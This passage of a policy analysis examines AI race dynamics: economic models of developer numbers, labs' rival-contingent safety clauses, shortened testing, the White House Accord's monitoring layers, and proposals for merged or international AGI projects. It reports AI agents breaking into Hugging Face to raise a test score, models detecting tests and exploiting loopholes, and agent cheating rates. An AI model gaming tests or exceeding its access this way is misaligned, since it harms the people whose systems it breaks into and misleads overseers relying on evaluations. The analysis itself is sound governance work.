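This is the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues concluded about information, but both results can be true. Teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close only frightens them. In the newer model, a company can punish a rival for speeding up, but only if it finds out. Developers who want to slow down together therefore need to know how fast the others are going, even if knowing makes some of them nervous.

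*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how trust affects a race between companies that can stop for good but cannot be sure that their rival is rational enough to stop too. With little trust, they always race until disaster, while with moderate trust they may either do so or stop at once. Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can at first make things worse, because each company is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop, but very fast detection makes stopping stable again.

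The formal results on trust cover only two companies, and trust would probably be harder to establish among more. If a company is 90 percent sure it can trust each rival, and the chances are independent, it can be 81 percent sure that it can trust both of two rivals and 66 percent sure that it can trust all of four.

### What decides whether a third developer helps or harms

| Model | What causes the catastrophe | Effect of adding a developer | Important assumption |
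|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner cut corners | Usually more risk | Each team chooses once, and only one wins |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Developers spent too little on safety | More risk | A newcomer brings no new resources |
| Gan | Hazards from all the developers add up | More risk | A head start helps to win a large prize |
| Polborn | The least careful player crosses a threshold | The second adds risk, and later ones reduce it | Winning is worth no more than surviving |
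| Choi and colleagues | A released product is unsafe | Only two companies, which may release too early or too late | Companies can withdraw a product |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The leader gets ahead of safety research | Only two companies, which may keep to a slower pace | Each sees and answers what the other does |
| Tan | A company deploys too early | Two companies are enough for a dangerous race | Restraint does not change what the rival does |

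The most important assumption is how the developers' risks combine. If a single flawed model can cause a catastrophe, as may be true of accidents or biological weapons, each new developer adds to the risk unless the others become much more careful. Polborn's threshold fits a danger that lies in the technology itself. If any AI above a certain capability would escape control, whoever built it, the risk depends only on the leader, and another equally careful developer adds nothing to it.

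The source of a newcomer's resources matters less than one might expect. Risk rises both in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where the newcomer takes chips from other developers, and in Gan's, where it brings its own.

The models mostly treat developers as equals, which exaggerates the effect of a small newcomer. In Gan's model, a developer a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level, so it has less reason to hurry. A third developer that stayed a year behind would put less pressure on the leaders than the table of results suggests.

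The risk added by another developer also depends on how many there are already. In the simplest version of the 2013 model, with μ and e both at 1, going from two teams to three adds 17 points of risk, while going from five to six adds only 3. Since there are already about five frontier developers, in these models the step that Musk proposed in 2023 would have added much more risk than one more developer would today.

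The newcomer's attitude to risk may matter more than the number of developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a publicly supported developer that put safety ahead of speed could improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private companies to be more careful. Gan's numbers suggest that such a developer could be too cautious to have this effect. If it kept to the common-rule pace of 69 months, it would finish about four years after its racing rivals, which would give them little reason to slow down. To influence them, it would have to be fast enough to have a chance of winning, and it would then face some of the same temptation to race.

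## Whether rivalry has raised or lowered safety practice

Outsiders can partly check how developers respond to rivals by looking at what they have promised, how long they test their models and which safeguards they have copied from each other. The evidence is mixed. Since 2023, most large developers have adopted safety practices that one or two of them started, but several have also reserved the right to relax those practices if their rivals are less careful.

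### Promises that depend on rivals

In its first safety framework, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Later frameworks tied some promises to what competitors did:

| Framework | What rivals would have to do | What the developer could then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Reach a dangerous capability, or come close, without equivalent safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
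| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | None specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" | "we may adjust our requirements" | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay "more protective" than the rival |

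The usual justification for relaxing safeguards in response to rivals is that a safeguard does little good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This argument is reasonable for a model that could help someone attack a computer network, but much weaker for accidents, because a rival's badly controlled AI does not make a developer's own AI less likely to escape control.

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the three, and it would have to announce any use of the clause. But the least careful developer still determines how far the others may lower their safeguards. Suppose each developer's safeguards have a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. The lowest score is then 33 on average with two developers, 25 with three and 17 with five. If everyone relied on a clause like OpenAI's, each new developer would tend to reduce the minimum safeguards the others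 had to keep.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Time reported that under the new policy, the company would delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

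Anthropic withdrew a safety commitment and gave its rivals as the reason, which is the most direct evidence for a race to the bottom. However, its conduct may have changed less than its promise, because it had not announced any pause under the old policy. The new condition would also do little if every developer adopted it, since only the leader would ever have to slow down, and only if it knew it was leading.

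### Less time for testing

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

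The timing fits the sources' explanation, since OpenAI had no close competitor while it was testing GPT-4. But developers now release models more often and in smaller steps, and an automated test can do in a day what used to take people weeks. The number of days spent testing is therefore a poor measure unless one also knows what the testers did.

Some developers have released models before publishing the safety results. Google did so with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI published its results for Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model in July 2025.

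Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times investigation which reported that OpenAI executives dismissed staff warnings about safety problems months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. In the best-known incident, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a developer can stop on its own during a race, although OpenAI did so after the harm had occurred.

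Testing has also become less informative, for reasons that have little to do with rivalry and would affect a monopolist too. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Who followed whom

| Practice | Who started it | Who followed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023; Google DeepMind, May 2024; Meta and xAI, February 2025 |
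| Safety results published with a leading language model, often as a "system card" | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic, July 2023; Google, December 2023; xAI, August 2025 |
| Agreement to let the US government test models before release | OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Google, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 |
| Outside evaluators with the access of an employee | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI promised the same on the same day |

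The May 2026 agreements come from Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

Governments explain part of what looks like a race to the top. Google DeepMind published its safety framework four days before an international summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to publish one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs in the days before Paris, though xAI's was only a draft. They may have been keeping their promise to governments more than responding to Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and xAI also took more than twenty months to follow two of their competitors in agreeing to government testing.

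In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he thinks the race to the top works. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in believing this, but the mechanism is plausible because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other company about what recruits want.

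Better evidence comes from safeguards that make a product less appealing to customers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic did this in May, OpenAI in July and Google in August. Such protections annoy paying customers because they also block some legitimate questions from biologists. All three companies accepted this drawback while competing closely, without waiting for a law to require the protections.

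However, developers can copy loopholes as easily as safeguards. Google and OpenAI added their clauses about rivals within six months of Anthropic's October 2024 version.

### One test for several developers

Published frameworks do not show how models behave. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly tracks how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios.

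| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 percent |

SpaceXAI is the newest of these four developers, and Grok's result fits the idea that late entrants do worse, but the rest of the table does not fit it. Anthropic was founded eleven years after DeepMind and six years after OpenAI, yet its model cheated about half as often as Google's better model. The makers of open-weight models are also followers, and Z.AI's weak safeguards against hacking and biology requests lend the idea some further support. But a developer can be behind for many reasons, such as having less money or caring less about safety, and these would affect its models regardless of how many rivals it had.

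Google's two models had the third-best result here and the worst, differing by a factor of nearly eight, although the company had the same rivals and the same safety framework for both. The models belong to different generations, so Google may have improved its training in between, or it may have put less work into the Flash model. Either way, a single model, including Grok 4.7, is a poor guide to its developer.

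OpenAI's result is also hard to reconcile with the reports of hurried testing and ignored warnings. The company may have learned from the Hugging Face breach, or its model may be better at detecting when it is being tested. Cheating is also only one kind of unsafe behaviour, and a model that never cheats may still give someone instructions for making something dangerous.

### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

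In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July employees of several developers signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier". Fudenberg and Koh note that it eventually collected more than 1,300 signatures from computer scientists. The signers thought the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace deliberately, Fortune (2026) reported.

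In September Amodei took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same flaws could take over the whole internet. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but that an extra year or two in 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

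The plan has three steps:

1. Each developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's. They check training as well as finished models, and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

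Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same, in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). This is the fastest case of one developer matching another's safety promise. But Altman added that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so both companies may have been reacting to the same breach.

The second and third steps are not binding. A market-leading developer quoted by Lawfare expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did so too, but each company can say this and still wait for the others to go first. A direct agreement between the companies to slow down or pause could also break antitrust law.

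On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which proposes a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and general pacing. Anthropic also went a little further on its own than its prospectus had suggested a month earlier. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, Parekh reports.

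Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap between 14 days and 60 or more is a rough sign of how much caution Anthropic thinks it cannot take on alone. It is rough because people often ask legislators for more than they expect to get, and because a company can start a short wait at once. Investors do not seem to have minded the voluntary steps. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, which is consistent with investors rewarding caution, though one morning of trading is weak evidence.

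Critics doubt that Amodei is the right person to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei promotes his proposal as giving developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A common slowdown would benefit the leader most, so the proposal is weak evidence that Anthropic is willing to sacrifice its own interests. The six-week delay is better evidence, because Anthropic loses that time whether or not anyone joins it.

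Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards more powerful AI as well as better safeguards, and thinks even Anthropic's safeguards are far from adequate. Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, because Trump prefers that name. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

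1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

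CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that Trump called the commitments "morally binding". They have no legal force, although the text leaves room for later laws. Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed the companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

| | Amodei's proposal | White House Accord |
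|---|---|---|
| Who has accepted it | Anthropic for the first step, and OpenAI by a promise to match it | Five developers and Nvidia |
| Outside scrutiny | Evaluators inside the company, who also look at training | An auditor who checks whether the controls work |
| Speed | Anthropic's own short delays; legal limits proposed for everyone | No limit |
| Penalties | None unless legislators adopt them | None |

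The Accord could still reduce one kind of race to the bottom. If a company cut its testing to release a model sooner, an auditor might notice and tell the board. The Accord would not slow the race itself, as Gan argues. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers did not sign, so a signer that slowed down to satisfy its auditor would still compete with them.

The signers are due to hire auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The reliability of the audits depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported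 pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less. AI developers that hire their own auditors will be using the arrangement that produced the inaccurate reports in Gujarat.

### What would isolate the effect of numbers

None of this evidence shows how adding one more developer affects safety. The number of strong developers grew between 2023 and 2026, but the models also became more dangerous, the companies became richer, and governments began to intervene. Fortune reported that the US government made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 and split it into restricted tiers, after making Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks. Someone who measured only the time between training and release might mistake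 a delay imposed by the government for patience on the developer's part.

Comparing developers with one another does not show whether rivalry has raised or lowered safety practice either, because OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI all face much the same rivals at any given time. Gray Swan's results may show which of them trains its models more carefully, but not how any of them would behave with fewer competitors.

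A useful comparison needs a rival to enter or leave one market for reasons unrelated to safety, while similar markets stay as they were. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013), a study of vehicle emissions tests in New York State, comes close to this. Inspection stations with more competitors nearby passed more cars. The result may not carry over to AI, because car owners nearly always want to pass, while AI customers want both fewer refusals and fewer accidents.

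The closest equivalent in AI would be a comparison of products within the same companies. The US chip rule of November 2026 may delay Chinese open-weight models for reasons unrelated to how carefully American developers test. If those developers then spent more time testing the products that compete most directly with open models, but not their other products, rivalry had probably been shortening the tests. The Accord and Anthropic's delays began at about the same time, but they should affect both groups of products, so the comparison would remove much of their influence.

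Outsiders lack the data to study how developers' safety practices change when a rival falls behind. Such a study would need the dates when training ended, the hours testers worked, the compute used for safety research, and a record of the warnings managers overruled. Embedded evaluators could collect all of these if the developers agreed on common definitions and let them publish the results. With only about five developers, the answer would still be uncertain, but it would be based on what companies did rather than what they had promised.

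## Proposals to choose the number of developers: one project, several, or a public one

Investors, cloud companies and a few founders have so far decided how many frontier developers there are. Governments could decide instead, by merging the existing developers, building a new one with their allies, or paying for a public developer that competes with the companies.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would control it | Effect on the number of racers |
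|---|---|---|---|
| One Western project | The US government, the merged companies or both | The US government, or a company working closely with it | Leaves one American developer |
| US-led allied partnership | The US, its allies, companies and investors | Mainly the US government | Might add one at first, then absorbs the others |
| International project ("Intelsat for AGI") | Member countries and other shareholders | The US for ordinary decisions; two thirds of the votes for major ones | Leaves one developer among the members |
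| Allied project without the US | European and other allied governments | The same governments | Adds one |
| Apertus, Switzerland's public model | Swiss public institutions | Swiss public universities | None, because it is far from the frontier |

### Merging the Western developers

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, analyses the first option in detail. It was published by the research organisation Forethought, and "Western" in the title mostly means American. The US government would create the single project by merging the existing developers or shutting down all but the leader. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act, the law that Pete Hegseth raised against Anthropic.

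A merger would leave no other Western developer to race against, but Davidson and Hadshar expect two things to reduce the benefit: teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain several developers without merging them. A merger would also remove rivals' reasons to examine one another's models and publish safety research. Davidson and Hadshar's confidence in regulation looks a little high two years later, since the White House Accord sets no limit on speed. But the government delayed one OpenAI model and suspended two of Anthropic's in 2026, so it can hold back a developer without owning it.

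The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project could pool the developers' compute, and a larger American lead would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, three and a half times as much as OpenAI alone. But merging would provide that gain only once, and OpenAI's compute would grow by the same factor in about eleven months at its 2023 to 2025 rate.

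Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that merging American developers into one project would intensify the race with China. China might respond by merging its own developers, or by trying to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. If politicians had created it to beat China, they would also find it harder to pause.

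One project would be easier to protect against theft in some ways, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and more help from the government, but it would also be a more attractive target. A reader who replied to the analysis argued that several developers are only as secure as the weakest of them. In the reader's invented example, an attacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three projects, the attacker must divide its effort and has a 33 percent chance against each, but the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 70 percent. Three projects would be as safe as one only if the chance against each fell to about 21 percent.

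One of the authors replied that what matters is whether security is good enough, and expected that the US government could protect two to five projects against most state attackers. That may be true, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) says that none of the companies could reliably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees in 2024.

### The risk of concentrated power

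Davidson and Hadshar oppose a merger mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with the skill and the motive to expose misconduct. It could also keep its best models for itself without losing customers to a rival. And it would work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could, because there is only one president to deal with. They worry that a small group could use such a project to seize power, perhaps by training models with "secret loyalties", or hidden biases towards that group's interests.

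Rules could reduce this danger by requiring the project to publish its risk assessments, stay out of lobbying and the media, and let many companies adapt and sell its models. But its leaders could later drop these rules, whereas a company with rivals has to keep selling good products to survive. The Pentagon dispute became public because a supplier outside the government refused the government's terms, and a government project might have nobody able to refuse.

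Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case in which AI quickly improves itself far beyond human ability. The first project to build AGI might then be able to disarm other countries or prevent them from building their own AGI. That would make it a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one. A company is the least likely kind of project to reach that position, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force. Only other countries could restrain a government's own project, for example by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment.

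Forethought claims only that nobody can rule this out. For it to happen, the leader would have to gain an overwhelming advantage before anyone caught up. Open-weight models currently trail the leaders by about four months, so either AI progress would have to become much faster or the followers would have to fall much further behind.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that a merger is "probably net bad", but say this is very uncertain. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals at under 10 percent. People who think the chance is much higher have more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for a slower race, provided that competition from China does not cancel out the slowdown. Davidson and Hadshar also think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A well-supervised single project could be better than several badly regulated companies,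 but a badly supervised one could be worse than several well-regulated companies.

### Is each extra project another chance of disaster?

In the strongest reply to Davidson and Hadshar, a critic compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains some deadly balls. Each project draws separately, so more projects mean more danger even if nobody hurries. This holds only if one dangerous AI is enough to cause a disaster, as with the flawed models in the earlier example. The critic thinks one is enough, because attack is easier than defence, so a safe AI built a few months earlier would not protect anyone.

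Davidson replied that one good project might also save the rest. It could find a reliable way to give AI the right goals, prove by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or show that a careful developer can succeed commercially. Several projects would be more likely to do this than one, unless the single project's larger resources made up for having fewer attempts.

The critic doubted that a company would give such a valuable discovery to its competitors. Developers' behaviour since then supports both sides. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's outside evaluators on the same day, but developers have mostly copied practices that barely reduce their technical lead. Davidson expected the benefit of several projects to outweigh the danger for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design weapons that could end the world.

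In a later reply, the author, apparently Davidson again, was more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. This position is more useful than a simple choice between one project and many, because two projects could still check each other while making fewer separate attempts than today's five developers. But the number two rests on judgement, and in some of the economic models developers are least careful when there are exactly two.

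Other readers thought a merger would mainly slow AI down, which some of them would welcome. One gave the example of fusion energy research, where progress slowed after governments concentrated their money on a few large reactors. Another answered that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics. Davidson did not want a slowdown caused by bureaucracy, because bureaucracy would also make the project less competent at safety.

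Davidson and Hadshar also describe a compromise. One project would do the initial training and safety tests, then have to share its models with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would remove the race within the West to train stronger models, while still giving customers a choice of suppliers. But all of the suppliers would depend on the same project, so they could not offer an alternative if it trained something harmful into the model or withheld its best work.

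### A partnership of the United States, its allies and the companies

Belfield proposes sharing the project with American allies such as Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and members of the EU. It would follow the example of the F-35 fighter jet, which an American company builds with money and parts from several allied countries. Governments, technology companies and large investors would contribute. They would start with a pilot that trained one frontier model, and pay for a larger computing cluster only if the pilot went well.

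Private developers could keep working on their own at first. If the partnership succeeded, chip makers would sell it their newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively. Companies that stayed outside could train smaller models or build products on the partnership's models. The scheme would therefore end independent frontier development without a ban, by denying outside companies the chips they need.

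Belfield compares this partnership with private companies and a purely national project on seven criteria. He ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. He ranks a national project higher for security and private companies higher for feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and he offers them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

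Some of the first places depend on the allies having real influence. Yet Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after informing or consulting the others, because a formal vote could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. An ally that objected could withdraw, but it would face a hold-up problem because the machines would be in the United States and it could lose access to them after helping to pay for them. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have a better outside option than most, because the project would still need Dutch equipment and Taiwanese chips for its next cluster.

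The financial argument has also weakened. In 2024, Belfield thought a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be a gamble that could threaten a company's survival, which gave companies a reason to share the cost with governments. But five companies planned to invest up to $828 billion in 2026 alone. They may still want government help with power supplies and security, but they are less likely to give up control in exchange for public money.

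### An international project with votes

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes giving the allies formal powers. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote it, models the project on Intelsat, an international organisation created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

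Founders would pay and vote in proportion to their shares. The United States would hold 52 percent, and the other eight founders would hold a combined 15 percent. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive 10 percent, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Of that, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other founders a combined $150 billion.

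Ordinary decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These decisions include the basic goals of the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

The voting rule has a possible flaw. Companies would receive profits but no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only the shares that countries held, the American share of the votes would be:

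52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5 percent

That is just over two thirds, so the United States could win the vote on a major decision by itself. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six founders agree, which the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out.

The allies would also have physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and each founding country's leader could shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. Unlike consultation alone, these measures would preserve the allies' influence after they had paid. They would also let any founder threaten a shutdown to get better terms. MacAskill recognises that the United States might refuse, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able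 to destroy only those.

Private developers would have three roles left:

- They could compete for the contract to build the project's AI. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates.
- Those worth more than $1 trillion could become members and buy shares.
- They could train their own models with up to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Above that limit they would need approval, and inspectors would check that the model could not do much AI research by itself.

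The limit would affect only large developers. A cluster of 220,000 H100 chips, about as many chips as Colossus 1 has, would take a little over four months to reach it when running at 40 percent of top speed. The condition about AI research might matter more, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models already help to develop their successors. The leading companies probably could not train their next models outside the project, except as its contractors.

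The design would leave one developer among the members, with enough funding to train models three or ten times larger than anyone otherwise would. MacAskill accepts that this could bring AGI sooner, because he thinks a large lead would let a project pause at critical moments. This is risky because the faster progress is certain, while the pause depends on the members agreeing to it later.

Countries that trained frontier models without permission would lose all AI-related trade with the members. China would therefore have to choose between giving up its own frontier developers and racing against a much larger rival. The history of the original Intelsat also suggests that such a monopoly may not last. It faced competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001, according to Forethought's *Intelsat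 as a Model for International AGI Governance*.

MacAskill has become less sure that an international project is desirable. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself at a moderate pace, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals.

### Public developers

Two public universities in Switzerland, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built a public model called Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. Unlike most open-weight models, Apertus is fully open source, so other researchers can check how it was trained and, with enough chips, repeat the training.

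EPFL's *Apertus* reports that the supercomputing centre contributed more than 10 million hours of chip time to Apertus and several related research models, and that the board overseeing the two universities provided further funding. SpaceX charged Anthropic about $5.30 an hour per chip in June 2026. At that price, 10 million hours would cost about $53 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on computing for research and future models on an average day in the first half of 2026. The Swiss probably paid less, because they used their own machine.

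An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it came out (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). The estimate is credible because it is unflattering and Artificialy has a commercial interest in praising the model. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, follows instructions better and can interpret images. But the largest Apertus model, the original 70-billion-parameter version, remains well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Version 2.0 is due in 2027.

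Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, said in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. People have downloaded the model more than four million times, although its developers know of only about 70 organisations outside the project that have used it. Apertus gives some public bodies an alternative to commercial providers for modest tasks, but it puts almost no competitive pressure on the leading developers.

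Singapore's public AI programme has adapted Apertus and other models to South-East Asian languages, which costs far less than training a large model from scratch. Other governments have spent more on computing hardware than on models. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer cost £585 million, according to Belfield, who also lists American, British and European plans for public computing power. That sum would have covered only about two weeks of Anthropic's research computing in early 2026.

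A public developer at the frontier would need far more money. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering proposals for €100 billion of AI research over five to seven years, inspired by CERN, the European physics laboratory. That is €14–20 billion a year in total, less than half of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute alone in 2026. Forethought mentions an "Airbus for AGI", after the aircraft maker that France, Germany, Spain and Britain set up partly to avoid depending on an American monopoly. Airbus now sells more than half of large airliners, so a public latecomer can succeed if governments support it for long enough. But Airbus had decades to catch up, and aircraft designs stay current much longer than AI models, which can go out of date in months.

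A developer of this kind would add another competitor to the race. According to economic models, it could make the others more careful if it put safety first and stayed close enough to the lead to influence them. European governments might find that hard, because voters who had paid €100 billion to reduce their dependence on American companies would probably want results quickly.

Belfield and MacAskill both see an allied project mainly as a bargaining threat. Such a project could combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Belfield doubts the allies would carry out the threat, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. But if the threat persuaded the United States to share control of a joint project, the allies would gain influence without building a competitor.
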